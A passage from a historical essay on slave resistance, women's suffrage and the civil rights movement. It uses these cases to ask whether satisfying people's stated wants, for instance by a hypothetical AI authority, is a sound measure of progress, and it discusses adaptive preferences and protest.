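Marques replies that in most Western countries, any revolts that preceded the emancipation law came decades or even centuries earlier. He also points out that slaves resisted in antiquity and the Middle Ages without bringing about abolition, which is close to Tam's reason for doubting that rebellion explains the timing of the British breakthrough. He objects to treating every escape, poisoning and suicide as an attack on slavery as an institution, because someone who fled a plantation may have wanted only to be free of it. Some of the conspiracies that historians count as resistance may never have existed, since the evidence is often a confession obtained by torture.

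He adds that even where revolts and emancipation went together, historians have usually reversed cause and effect. Some evidence supports this. In Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831, enslaved people had heard rumours that the king or Parliament had already freed them and that their masters were hiding it. British campaigning therefore helped to set off the revolts that are said to have led Britain to end slavery.

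Marques seems right that revolts were not the general cause of emancipation. But he looks for a "direct, necessary or sufficient correlation" between revolts and emancipation laws, which is too strict a test for any single case. Heavy rain causes floods even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. His point about antiquity has a similar weakness. A slave revolt in Roman Sicily had no antislavery public to impress, but the Jamaican rising did, so similar acts could have had different results. The rebels and British campaigners also influenced each other, which counts equally against crediting either group alone.

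Some of the disagreement may come from confusing the question of who built the antislavery movement with the question of who ended slavery. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy writes that scholars distinguish abolitionism, a social movement made up largely of white Britons, from abolition, the ending of slavery, to which enslaved people in the Americas contributed a great deal. Enslaved people could have had little to do with founding the London society and still have done much to make slavery too dangerous to keep.

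Revolts could also set back abolition. The news from Saint-Domingue hurt the British campaign in the 1790s, and defenders of slavery cited the killings there for generations. The revolt in Jamaica also hardened the planters' resistance, but they didn't have the final decision, and their reaction lost them support in London. Whether a revolt delayed emancipation therefore depended partly on whether the people whose resistance it hardened had the power to decide.

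### The general strike

When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the South had nearly four million slaves. Most of them did not revolt. At first they watched, because it was pointless to run to an army that would send them back. Once it became clear that Union troops would not or could not return fugitives, slaves left the plantations wherever the troops came near. The sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois called this a general strike in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935).

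On 24 May 1861, three enslaved men who had been building Confederate fortifications reached Fortress Monroe, a Union post in Virginia. Its commander, Benjamin Butler, declared them "contraband of war" and put them to work for the Union. By 30 July, about 900 people had followed them. Du Bois estimates that the strike eventually involved perhaps half a million people and supplied 200,000 soldiers. About 40,000 of those soldiers died, mostly of disease. In the refugee camps, people went hungry and half-naked through the winter, and Union soldiers often abused them. Du Bois takes this as evidence that the people who fled were not merely tired of working, since anyone who wanted peace and quiet would have been better off on the plantation.

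Each departure took a worker from the Confederacy and usually gave one to the Union. In 1861, an Alabama newspaper editor had called slavery a "tower of strength" in war. The editor calculated that the South could send a tenth of its white population to fight while slaves kept the farms going, but didn't consider that the slaves might leave.

The historian James Oakes, in *DuBois's "General Strike"*, accepts the core of this account but thinks Du Bois misunderstood the North. Du Bois says the government neither planned nor foresaw that slaves would flee to its armies. Oakes shows that antislavery politicians had been predicting it for decades, and that former president John Quincy Adams had argued in the 1830s that the Constitution's war powers would allow the government to free slaves. Lincoln's cabinet approved Butler's decision within days of his first letter. In Oakes's view, the strike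 succeeded largely because it fitted what the Republican Party already wanted.

Oakes makes the stronger case about the party's intentions. But Du Bois lists several generals who turned fugitives away or let owners collect them from camp, and Lincoln reversed an early order that freed slaves in Missouri. A party could oppose slavery and still put off emancipation, though delay became harder as thousands of fugitives arrived asking for work. The strikers' leverage also depended on being able to reach the Union army. Du Bois estimates that for every slave who escaped to the army, ten remained on plantations it had not reached.

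### The contented slave

The flight to Union lines cast doubt on slaveholders' decades-old claim that their slaves were happy. Scanlan traces the British version of this claim. Under attack from abolitionists, planters began to describe their slaves as contented peasants, better off than many farm labourers in Britain. They emphasised the provision grounds, small plots where slaves grew their own food. One planter's manual compared a sugar planter to a Roman dictator who gives up his triumph to till a little farm. The planters' picture resembled Kant's Arcadia, except that it relied on gangs of forced labourers. Many abolitionists also liked the idea of a contented peasantry and wanted to make it real. Wilberforce hoped that the slaves would eventually become a "free, moral, industrious and happy peasantry", and in 1833 a pro-slavery speaker quoted his speeches with approval.

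American slaveholders and their sympathisers continued to claim during the Civil War that enslaved people were content. One London paper complained that slaves "obstinately refuse to run away". In 1865, after hundreds of thousands of enslaved people had left, the governor of Florida praised their devotion and said there had been scarcely one voluntary desertion.

Frederick Douglass explained in his 1845 *Narrative* why slaves' reports of contentment were weak evidence that they were content. A slave on a large Maryland estate met a stranger on the road who asked whether his master treated him well, and he said no. The stranger was his master, who owned so many people that they didn't all know him by sight. A few weeks later, the master sold the slave to a Georgia trader. Douglass adds that masters sent spies among their slaves to find out what they thought. Slaves therefore almost always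 told anyone who asked that they were content and their masters kind, whether or not it was true.

Some contentment may have been sincere, but Douglass thought that masters had to manufacture it. "To make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one," he wrote. Such a person must see no inconsistency in slavery and feel that it is right. This contentment is an adaptive preference that masters produced deliberately. When Douglass was a boy in Baltimore, Hugh Auld, the man he lived with, forbade his wife to keep teaching Douglass to read because, Auld said, it would make the boy discontented and unhappy. Douglass found that it did. A system that aimed only to keep him satisfied would also have had to stop the lessons.

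Douglass also described placation, which removes a complaint with comforts or distractions but leaves its cause in place. Masters gave their slaves the days between Christmas and New Year as a holiday and disapproved of anyone who spent it working. They encouraged drinking, and some bet on whose slave could drink the most whisky without getting drunk. Douglass called these holidays "safety-valves" for the spirit of rebellion and was sure that slaves would rise at once if their masters abolished them. He thought masters also encouraged drunkenness to disgust slaves with freedom by giving them a miserable imitation of it. He said that slaves were rather glad to return to the fields when the week ended.

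Douglass's account is one man's testimony, written to persuade readers to support abolition, and nobody could test his prediction. The Jamaican rising began at Christmas, when enslaved people had free time and could meet, so holidays could also help people organise. But Douglass had lived through these holidays and was describing their effect on himself as well as on others.

But Douglass also noticed that whenever his condition improved, he wanted freedom more and began to plan for it. Later, he earned wages in the Baltimore shipyards and had to hand them over to Auld, who sometimes gave him back six cents out of six dollars to encourage him. Douglass took the coins as an admission that he had a right to the whole sum. Du Bois's account of 1861 fits this. He says that slaves who lived in cities, worked for hire or could read were among those who followed the war most carefully. These slaves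 often had more comfort and independence than most.

So the third step of the argument about AI, that satisfying people's wants would leave few of them discontented, looks doubtful for someone like Douglass. He wanted to stop being another man's property, so small comforts would not have satisfied him, and a system that did satisfy him would have had to free him. A person whom slavery had made thoughtless is a harder case, because that person would have honestly reported being satisfied. What people do when they have a safe way out is better evidence of what they want than what they report, as Anderson argued about slaves who escaped to the North. But most slaves never came within reach of a Union army, so the fact that they stayed is very weak evidence of what they wanted.

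### What freedom came to mean

Emancipation did not settle what freed people would be allowed to do. Many white abolitionists assumed that freed people would go on growing sugar or cotton for wages under white managers. Joseph Sturge and Thomas Harvey, leading British abolitionists, expected a labourer on regular wages to live better than a smallholder. The 1833 Act fell short even of wage labour, making most former slaves work for their old masters for several more years, largely unpaid, as "apprentices".

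In her lecture on free labour, Anderson treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as experiments whose terms the freed people contested. She concludes that in all three they won more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them, and that they partly corrected racist beliefs about black people.

In Saint-Domingue, Toussaint Louverture, who had once been a slave himself, tried to put freed people back on the plantations. By 1795 he controlled the colony and wanted to revive its exports, so he returned many estates to their former owners' families and expected labourers to work on them. To many labourers, freedom meant directing their own work, farming their own land and selling what they did not eat. Evidently, a ruler could have suffered under slavery and still not know what other former slaves wanted.

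Jamaica's apprentices protested that they needed no training for work they had done all their lives, and apprenticeship ended in 1838. The planters still held political power, because almost no freed people gained the vote in the 1830s. *A New System of Restraint*, a study of Jamaican politics after emancipation, describes how the planters passed dozens of laws to regiment free labour. The planters did not anticipate how many black Jamaicans would acquire land, which gave them a basis for political power of their own. The conflict continued until the Morant Bay Rebellion of 1865.

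American freed people made similar choices in smaller ways. The Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Land and Labor, 1866–1867* describes women who declined to work for white employers when their families could manage without the wages. They looked after their children, gardens and poultry instead, and a Georgia planter complained that this threatened the Southern social order. Near Norfolk, Virginia, people who could live by short-term jobs or by clearing wild land avoided signing year-long contracts. Many others had hoped to farm their own land, but President Andrew Johnson returned the land to its previous owners. According to Schlager Group's *Sharecropper Contract*, they accepted sharecropping as a compromise, preferring it to contracts for gang labour. The terms were poor and often left families in debt.

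Someone can accept that slavery violates a person's rights without knowing whether a free woman may stay out of the cotton field, or whether freedom means a wage or a farm. Freed people answered these questions by refusing particular kinds of work, so their refusals helped determine what the new rule required as well as creating pressure to adopt it. Their employers often attributed the refusals to laziness. But Du Bois reports that freed people at Port Royal in South Carolina worked willingly, and that they wanted land to work and ownership of what they produced.

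Someone might have learned all this by asking. In January 1863, General Nathaniel Banks, then commanding in Louisiana, ordered freed people without means of support to work, and tried to send them back to the plantations under half-military discipline. The plan failed because they would not work on those terms. Banks then chose black representatives to investigate conditions and report what people needed. Du Bois says they made a faithful survey and that the system Banks built afterwards ran well. Banks could have sent them before he issued the order, but he began to investigate only after widespread protest.

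## Votes for women

In November 1895, Massachusetts asked its women whether they should be able to vote in town and city elections, and only about 4% of those entitled to answer did. Campaigners for votes for women had to explain why so few of the women they spoke for seemed to share their discontent.

### The referendum of 1895

Massachusetts women gained the right to vote for their local school committees in 1879. In 1895 the legislature asked all men and women who qualified for that vote, "Is it expedient that municipal suffrage be granted to women?" The Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016) explains that the result was not binding.

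| | Qualified to register | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | at least 575,000 | 22,204 | 861 |
| Men | about 561,000 | 86,970 | 186,976 |

Men voted against the 1895 proposal by more than two to one. Of the women who voted, 96% were in favour, but only about 4% of the women who could have registered voted. In 48 towns, no women voted yes. The men's and women's votes add up to the combined totals in Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures*.

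Both sides of the suffrage debate appealed to what women wanted. *No woman suffrage vote*, an anti-suffrage leaflet in the Lewis Suffrage Collection, said that women would not get the vote until most women wanted it. The Woman's Journal, a suffrage newspaper, admitted that most women were indifferent, but said that a large majority of those who cared either way wanted the vote, and that petitioners for suffrage had always outnumbered those against by at least five to one.

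Women had reasons other than indifference to stay at home. Some suffragists thought a non-binding vote was useless and called for a boycott. Women who opposed suffrage had to register as voters to say so, and the women's anti-suffrage association advised them not to, declaring that women's silence "will not mean consent, but opposition or indifference", according to the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*. Mount Holyoke College blames the low turnout largely on this campaign. The advice probably explains why only 861 women voted no, but it can't explain why supporters stayed away.

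Registering may have put off some supporters. In the town of Acton, 21 women registered and 20 of them voted. A local newspaper called five of them "brave ladies" for facing the registrars. But if half the qualified women favoured suffrage, only about one supporter in thirteen voted yes. Boycotts and embarrassment probably didn't keep that many from voting. The *Woman's Journal* seems to have been right that most women were indifferent.

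But women who had not asked for the vote often used it once they had it. In New Zealand, fewer than a quarter of adult women signed the suffrage petitions of 1893. For the general election later that year, 78% registered, and over 85% of those voted. By 1905 the turnout of registered women was 82%, compared with 84% for men. Turnout was lower in Australia, where about 40% of enrolled women voted in the federal election of 1903, compared with 53% of enrolled men. These figures don't prove that the women had wanted the vote all along, since some may have voted out of duty or because a party canvasser called. But in New Zealand, the small number of petitioners was a poor guide to how many women would take part.

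### Women who campaigned against the vote

The Massachusetts anti-suffrage association grew out of a committee that thirteen wealthy Boston women had formed in 1882. The women wrote petitions, which male allies read to legislators. The association claimed 36,761 members in *Anti-Suffrage Essays* (Bernbaum, 1916), a collection by women who had fought a second referendum. The association's president, Katharine Balch, listed doctors, teachers, cooks and housemaids among the members.

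The anti-suffragists' case rested on a division of labour in which men dealt with politics, and women with the home, the children and charity. In the collection, Alice George argues that women "are not a class, they are a sex", so the men of each social group already represent its women. Others thought that women had more influence without the vote, because they could advise husbands and officials without belonging to a party. Women also had legal privileges to lose. The law excused a woman who committed a misdemeanour in her husband's presence, because it presumed that she had acted under coercion.

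The National Park Service notes that many opponents of women's suffrage feared working-class, immigrant and black women would gain as much say as educated white women. Some black women opposed suffrage because they expected to be excluded from the vote.

Bernbaum, who edited the collection and wrote its introduction, gives two reasons why a woman who didn't want to vote might object to other women voting instead of just staying at home on election day. He argues that a vote is an obligation as well as a privilege, and that an honourable woman could not accept one and ignore it. He adds that party bosses win when respectable voters stay at home. This turns a preference about one's own life into a want about others, because the opponents wanted elections to be run without any women, even those who wished to vote.

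They ended up organising much as the suffragists did, speaking at legislative hearings, holding public meetings and opening storefronts, which they described as extensions of the home. So while people harmed by a rule may organise against it, people who are content with it will also organise if they think they are about to lose it.

### Why people complain of abuse first

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill rejected the claim that women accepted men's authority willingly. He argued that many did not, citing the thousands who had petitioned Parliament for the vote. He added that nobody could know how many more silently agreed with them, because women were taught to suppress such wishes as improper.

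Mill also thought that people under a long-established power tend to complain first that somebody abuses it, and only much later object to the power itself. His example is the serfs and burgesses of the Middle Ages, who even in their fiercest struggles asked for limits on the nobles' power to tyrannise over them and never for a share in authority. In the same way, women complained of violent husbands before they complained of the law that put husbands in charge. Many did not dare to complain even of the violence, since a wife who did usually had to go on living with the man she had accused. Custom made the husband's power seem natural because, as Mill wrote, "unnatural generally means only uncustomary".

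The American movement only partly fits this pattern. The convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848 demanded the vote alongside rights to property, wages, education and the custody of children. Its leaders saw the vote as the means of getting the rest. Mill's order describes the wider public better than the activists, who had begun objecting to the power itself decades before most women did.

Mill's argument also has a weakness. If fear and custom can explain silence, no amount of apparent contentment would count as evidence that people are content. Mill needs some way to tell a woman who has learned not to want the vote from one who has thought about it and doesn't want it.

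### Wants that shrink to fit

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes adaptive preferences, in which a person's wants adjust to what is available through a process that she neither chooses nor notices. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Adaptive preferences differ from those a person forms by deliberately training herself to want less, as a Stoic might, or by learning from experience. Someone who has lived in both the town and the country and prefers the country will probably go on preferring it if she moves, whereas someone who has adapted to prefer whichever place she is stuck in is likely to reverse her preference when her options change. Elster concludes that satisfying people's wants is a poor standard of justice if a lack of options has produced those wants.

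Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, gives an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). A survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although widows in that society were generally worse off. A government that allocated doctors according to complaints would have sent nearly all the doctors to the men.

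Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Nussbaum proposes judging people's circumstances by a list of central capabilities, whatever they say they want. The list includes being able to take part in political choices. A woman who has this capability may choose not to use it, so on this view giving women the vote respects those who would rather not vote.

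Elster's test can be applied to Massachusetts, where many former opponents of women's suffrage registered to vote after American women won that right in 1920. One said on election day, "I didn't believe in suffrage, but it's come," and explained that she was doing her political duty. Her behaviour had changed, but she did not say that she had come to want the vote. New Zealand's turnout is more suggestive, though it also measures behaviour rather than whether women wanted the vote.

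Reformers can easily misuse the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss anyone whose view of her own life differs from theirs. Bernbaum made this complaint in 1916. He wrote that suffragists were apt to call indifferent women "unenlightened", and that Massachusetts men took this as an insult to their mothers and wives, who had heard the arguments repeatedly. He also reported that suffragists opposed a 1913 bill that would have let women vote on the question again, and said they were afraid of the count. After 1895 they had good reason to be, even if they thought turnout was a bad measure of what women wanted.

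The philosopher Serene Khader develops the objection in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She argues that people who put up with deprivation often understand what is good for them. A woman who lets the men of her family eat first may want the food but also need the men's protection and goodwill, and eating last may be the best option she has. Khader reserves the term "adaptive" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up in better ones. Even when a preference meets this definition, Khader thinks outsiders should investigate it with the woman concerned and are not entitled to overrule her.

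By this standard, the leaders of the Massachusetts association hardly had adaptive preferences. They were rich and educated, and some of their husbands sat in the legislature. A vote for every woman might have reduced their influence, so their opposition may have been a shrewd judgement of their own interests. The term better describes a farmer's wife who had never considered the question because nobody had raised it with her, but the turnout figures don't distinguish her from the leaders.

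### Fear of revolution and the search for votes

Few legislators who extended the vote were responding to a majority of women, so they must have had other reasons. Research on why elites share power began mostly with working-class men. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites did it to avoid revolution. In their model, the poor are dangerous only occasionally, for example in a recession. The elite could offer them money then, but the poor know that it may take the money back once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote makes the offer credible because they can use it to defend their gains. Where the poor are a constant threat, the elite has to keep paying them anyway, so it may be able to avoid extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, developed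 a welfare state before it became a democracy.

Counting riots in the countries that reformed makes it difficult to test whether fear of revolution led governments to extend the vote, because people may riot when they think reform is near. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) instead measured the threat that European governments perceived between 1820 and 1938 by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. They found robust evidence that this threat was related to extensions of the vote. Revolutions abroad could also spread democratic ideas, though, so fear may not be the whole explanation.

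Between the British elections of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks in the Swing riots. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency and found that voters with more riots nearby elected more MPs who supported reform. Parliament passed the Reform Act in 1832. The labourers had rioted about wages and machines, and the Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men. It was also the first act to state explicitly that parliamentary voters had to be male.

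Fear of revolution explains votes for women less well than votes for poorer men. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), the political scientist Adam Przeworski compared countries across the world, from the beginnings of representative government. Both his statistics and the explicit statements of the people involved indicated that elites extended the vote to poorer men in response to revolutionary threats. Extensions to women seem to have come from electoral calculation. After poorer men gained the vote and formed parties, the parties considered whom women would vote for.

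Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, gives electoral calculation a similar role but thinks that women's movements were also necessary. About 44% of the countries that gave women the vote did so gradually, after some men already had it. In these countries, she argues, a party was more likely to support suffrage when it faced serious competition and expected to gain from women's votes. The movement supplied information about how women would vote and an organisation that could bring them to the polls. This explains some sudden reversals, such as that of Quebec's Liberals, who began to support suffrage when they hoped that women's votes would help them win in 1939.

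It also explains why ideology mattered less than one might expect. Teele found that the heads of state who presided over suffrage in 32 countries were divided almost equally between left, centre and right. Conservatives in Chile expected Catholic women to vote for them. When conservatives elsewhere had to accept reform, they often insisted that it cover only richer or older women, who they thought were safer voters. In 1907, Norway gave the vote only to women with property.

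Teele's evidence is weaker on how much the movements contributed. She acknowledges that there are no good figures for their size across countries over time, and Turkey enfranchised women without much of a local campaign. In *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, the historian DuBois objects to saying that governments "granted" the vote, because a women's movement had already demanded it in the overwhelming majority of cases. This doesn't prove that the movements caused the reforms. But politicians could hardly compete for women's votes until somebody had raised the idea of women voting, and the people who raised it were nearly always women.

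Finland doesn't fit neatly into either category. In October 1905, a general strike against Russian rule stopped trains, telephones, courts and schools for a week. Women took part, and a thousand women had met the year before to demand the vote. The tsar gave way, and in 1906 all men and women aged 24 or over could vote. Finnish women did conquer the vote, in a sense, but the pressure on the tsar came from a strike by both sexes over national self-government.

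### Militants, moderates and the war

British women had petitioned for the parliamentary vote since the 1860s without winning it. In 1903 Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union, whose members first heckled ministers, later smashed windows, and by 1913 were setting fire to buildings. Many went to prison, where some went on hunger strike and doctors force-fed them. Millicent Fawcett led a much larger federation that kept to lawful methods.

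In 1911, a bill to enfranchise some women passed its second reading in the Commons by 167 votes. In March 1912, a few weeks after a wave of window-smashing, a similar bill lost by 14. Militancy may have contributed to the defeat, but Irish MPs had also turned against the bill because they feared it would endanger self-government for Ireland. Bernbaum says British militancy also made Massachusetts men more determined to vote against women's suffrage, though he was far from neutral.

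*Militancy shines on the big screen* (Teele, 2015) gives more credit to the tens of thousands of non-militant suffragists, and especially to their alliance with the young Labour Party. Teele considers that alliance central to women's inclusion in the Representation of the People Act of 1918. In a later essay, she allows that militants may have helped by making moderates seem respectable, which gave the moderates access to the press and to politicians. Both claims could be true. The alliance is easier to trace, because it left a record of bargains and votes, than the effect of window-breaking on ministers' willingness to meet moderates such as Millicent Fawcett.

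The First World War probably helped women get the vote more because it forced Parliament to rewrite the voting rules than because of their war work. Men serving away from home had lost their residence qualification, and when Parliament had to change the rules for them, suffragists were organised well enough to insist on being included. People often describe the vote as a reward for war work because Pankhurst suspended militancy when the war began in 1914 and women got the vote before it ended. The 1918 Act doesn't fit this explanation well. It enfranchised women only from the age of 30, and only if they or their husbands met a property qualification, so it left out many of the young women who had made shells.

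In the United States, suffragists offered to support the First World War in exchange for the vote, according to Mass Moments, and President Woodrow Wilson eventually called suffrage a necessary war measure. But war was not a general cause of women's suffrage. Teele cites Daniel Hicks, who found that European countries and the Second World War account for the correlation between war and women's suffrage.

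In Britain, the war seems to explain when reform came, and the constitutional campaign explains much of why it included women. How much the militants added is uncertain. They made the question hard to ignore before 1914, but Parliament had still not given women the vote when the militants ended their campaign.

### What an authority would have done with the wants of 1895

An authority trying to satisfy people's stated wants would probably have refused Massachusetts women the vote in 1895. It would have found about 22,000 women in favour, a large majority of voting men against and more than half a million women who had not stated a view. It would have made the same decision in 1915, when only men voted and about 64% of them voted no, compared with 68% of male voters in 1895.

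Referendums elsewhere suggest what happens when reform depends on what those already in power want. Anthony and Harper (1902), in *The History of Woman Suffrage, Volume IV*, explain that most rights for women in the United States needed only an ordinary law or a decision by a few trustees, but full suffrage required amending the state constitution, which needed the consent of a majority of male voters. They thought this was the main reason suffrage lagged behind women's other rights. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by two to one in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971. But male voters did sometimes agree, as they had in Colorado in 1893, sixteen years after rejecting the same proposal.

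The authority could have avoided some of this by ignoring people's wants about what others should have and giving the vote to each woman who asked for it. About 22,000 women would then have voted in Massachusetts, and their success might have encouraged more to ask. But giving some people the vote affects everyone else, because voters help decide how everyone is governed. An authority that ignored wants about others would already be deciding which wants deserved to count, and opponents of suffrage could reasonably have complained that it had ignored theirs.

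An AI that tried to keep everyone satisfied would have done better with particular grievances. It could have let wives keep their wages, opened colleges to women and given mothers rights to their children, as women were asking. American states did much of this. Anthony and Harper say that by 1902 many states had granted every demand of 1848 except the vote, sometimes without any effort by the women who lived there. Opponents then argued that women had gained so much that they no longer needed the vote. The suffragists kept campaigning, so meeting their other demands did not satisfy them. It may have satisfied women who cared less about politics, but nobody measured that.

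Rights that women held without political power were also insecure. In Kentucky, women in three cities could vote on school matters until 1902, when more black women than white women turned out over a question that mattered to black residents. The legislature then took the vote away from all women in those cities. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who depend on a concession likewise can't stop others from withdrawing it. A benevolent authority might never withdraw women's rights, but women would have had to trust it not to.

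The authority's decision would also have affected what women came to want. Much of the change in opinion between 1895 and 1920 came after suffragists had spent years marching, petitioning and arguing with people who said they didn't want the vote. If the authority had kept the suffragists at home by satisfying enough of their other wants, it could have continued to find, accurately, that few women were asking for the vote.

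## The American civil rights movement

Pollsters in the 1960s regularly asked Americans about race and protest, and newspapers recorded where people marched or rioted. Researchers have used these records to estimate what the protests changed. Such estimates are hardly possible for abolition or votes for women. Their work helps to separate three effects of protest: putting an issue on the agenda, persuading people who disagreed, and making life harder for people who go on disagreeing.

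### Birmingham, 1963

About 40% of the people of Birmingham, Alabama, were black in 1963, but the city had no black police officers, firefighters, bus drivers or department-store sales clerks, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Birmingham campaign*. Black students had organised a boycott of downtown stores in 1962. Bhamwiki's *Selective Buying Campaign* reports that profits at some stores fell by as much as 40%. Several stores took down their "whites only" signs, but the city commission then threatened to revoke the business licences of stores that broke its segregation ordinances.

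Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister who led the local movement, invited Martin Luther King Jr. and his organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, to help. They began on 3 April 1963 with sit-ins at lunch counters and a boycott during the Easter shopping season. As Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Birmingham Campaign of 1963* explains, they hoped merchants would press the city to repeal the ordinances. The campaign started badly. Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner in charge of the police, had his officers arrest demonstrators politely, so national reporters found little to write about. Some established black leaders worked against the campaign, and most black residents stayed out of it.

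Their absence was weak evidence that they were content, since marching in Birmingham could lead to jail. In a national survey that month, recorded in the Roper Center's *iPOLL Search Results*, 72% of black respondents said they would join a peaceful march for equal rights in their own area. Only 8% thought King was moving too fast, and 21% thought he was not moving fast enough. These figures are rough because the survey included fewer than 200 black people. Still, discontent was clearly much more common than protest.

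On 2 May, the organisers sent schoolchildren to march. Connor filled the jails with them and then used police dogs and fire hoses to stop the protests. Newspapers across the country put photographs of this on their front pages, and President John F. Kennedy sent an official, Burke Marshall, to negotiate. Marshall persuaded King to call off the protests without any real concessions, but Shuttlesworth held out for better terms.

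According to the New York Times report reprinted in The 60s at 50's *Tuesday, April 2* (2013), large downtown stores would desegregate their lunch counters, rest rooms, fitting rooms and drinking fountains within 90 days. They would also hire and promote black workers without discrimination. The agreement committed white business and civic leaders, but not city officials. Global Nonviolent Action Database's *African Americans campaign for equal accommodations, Birmingham, Alabama, USA, 1963* lists the campaign's other demands, which included fair hiring by the city, a timetable for desegregating the schools and the reopening of parks that the city had closed to avoid desegregating them. Merchants could not grant these. Birmingham desegregated fully only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Supreme Court upheld it.

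The merchants had been losing a lot of money. Time's *The Boycott Road to Rights* put their average loss at $750,000 a week. The Federal Reserve's *Weekly Department Store Sales* (1963) provides an independent check, as it compared each city's sales with the same week of the previous year. Birmingham's sales were down only 3% in the first three months of the year, but fell 10% below the previous year's in the week ending 27 April, and 14%, 19% and 17% below in the next three weeks. Sales in Mobile, also in Alabama, stayed within 5% of the previous year's throughout those four weeks. The Federal Reserve warned that the changing date of Easter distorted comparisons up to 4 May, but Birmingham's two worst weeks came after that. By late June, the city's sales were back at or above their 1962 level.

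ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* quotes Andrew Young, an adviser to King, as saying that "the dynamics would have taken effect without Bull Connor and the dogs". The figures partly support him, since sales were already falling before Connor turned the hoses on children. But sales fell further afterwards, and *Time* reported that some of the loss came from white shoppers who stayed away because they feared violence, so the figures can't show how much of the decline came from the boycott and how much from fear.

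"I'm still a segregationist," Sidney Smyer, a property magnate who led the businessmen's side, said that May, but "I'm not a damn fool" (quoted by the historian Kevin Young). In *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders (2012) explains such concessions by comparing the harm a target suffers from disruption with the harm it would suffer from giving in. For Smyer, disruption had become the greater harm. City politicians didn't depend on black customers and had mostly white voters, so giving in probably still looked worse to them.

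Smyer's decision allowed black customers to sit down at a lunch counter, but it would hardly count as moral progress on Buchanan and Powell's narrow conception, because he exercised no moral powers in making it.

### King on tension and peace

Police arrested King on 12 April, during the slow first weeks of the campaign. Eight white Alabama clergymen had just published a statement that called the demonstrations unwise and untimely. It recommended negotiation and the courts instead. King answered them in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail".

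He replied that black leaders had already tried negotiating. Merchants had promised in 1962 to take down their segregation signs, but most of the signs stayed up or soon returned. King thought, as Douglass had, that privileged groups rarely give up their privileges voluntarily. He intended direct action to create enough tension that a community which had refused to negotiate would have to face the issue.

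King also writes that protesters don't create tension but only bring existing tension to the surface. He compares injustice to a boil that can't heal until someone opens it to the air. This is consistent with his claim that direct action produces tension if the crisis is new but the conflict behind it is old. Segregation in Birmingham depended on force even when no one was using any, because everyone knew what would happen to a black customer who sat at the wrong counter. Connor's polite arrests kept this out of sight, and his hoses showed it to people who had never been to Alabama. So King was making a claim about information, much like Anderson's claim that the powerful learn from contention what they have failed to notice.

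The letter's best-known complaint is about white moderates who prefer "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to "a positive peace which is the presence of justice". In October 1964, Gallup asked Americans whether black people should stop demonstrating now that they had made their point, "even though some of their demands have not been met", or had to keep demonstrating to get better jobs, housing and schools. According to the Roper Center, 73% wanted them to stop. In another survey in January 1967, 83% agreed that black people would be better off using the opportunities already available than spending so much time protesting.

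An AI that satisfied people's wants and judged its success by how few of them complained could not distinguish between King's two kinds of peace. Psychologists have since tested whether harmony between groups makes disadvantaged people less likely to press for change, which is roughly what King feared.

King's distinction doesn't show which side is right. White mobs also created tension when black children entered white schools, and segregationists bombed King's brother's house in response to the Birmingham agreement. King defines positive peace as the presence of justice, so people who disagree about what is just will also disagree about whether they have positive peace. His letter gives a separate test, under which a law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority but does not obey it itself, or if the minority had no vote in making it. Alabama's segregation laws failed on both counts.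 Tension could make people look at those laws, but an argument of this kind was needed to show what was wrong with them.

### What most Americans thought of the protests

Gallup repeatedly asked whether demonstrations would help or hurt. In 1961, it asked about "'sit-ins' at lunch counters, 'freedom buses,' and other demonstrations by Negroes", and whether they would hurt or help "the Negro's chances of being integrated in the South". In 1963 and 1964, it asked whether "mass demonstrations by Negroes" were more likely to help or hurt "the Negro's cause for racial equality". The Roper Center gives these results:

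| Poll | Help | Hurt |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 1961 | 28% | 57% |
| June 1963 | 27% | 60% |
| May 1964 | 16% | 74% |

The March on Washington, where King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech, was also unpopular. Shortly before it took place in August 1963, only 23% of Americans who had heard of the plan viewed it favourably.

President Lyndon Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act less than six weeks after the 1964 poll. It banned racial discrimination in employment and in places such as hotels and restaurants. The Voting Rights Act followed in August 1965. The sequence doesn't prove that the demonstrations produced either law, but any harm they did to the cause wasn't enough to stop Congress from passing them.

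Gallup asked people to predict the effect of tactics, so someone who wanted integration could answer "hurt" because he thought marches would anger his neighbours. People could also dislike activists but support government action. According to the Harris Poll (1964), Americans disapproved by two to one of northern students' efforts to push for civil rights in Mississippi, but they favoured by 72% to 28% sending federal troops there if violence broke out.

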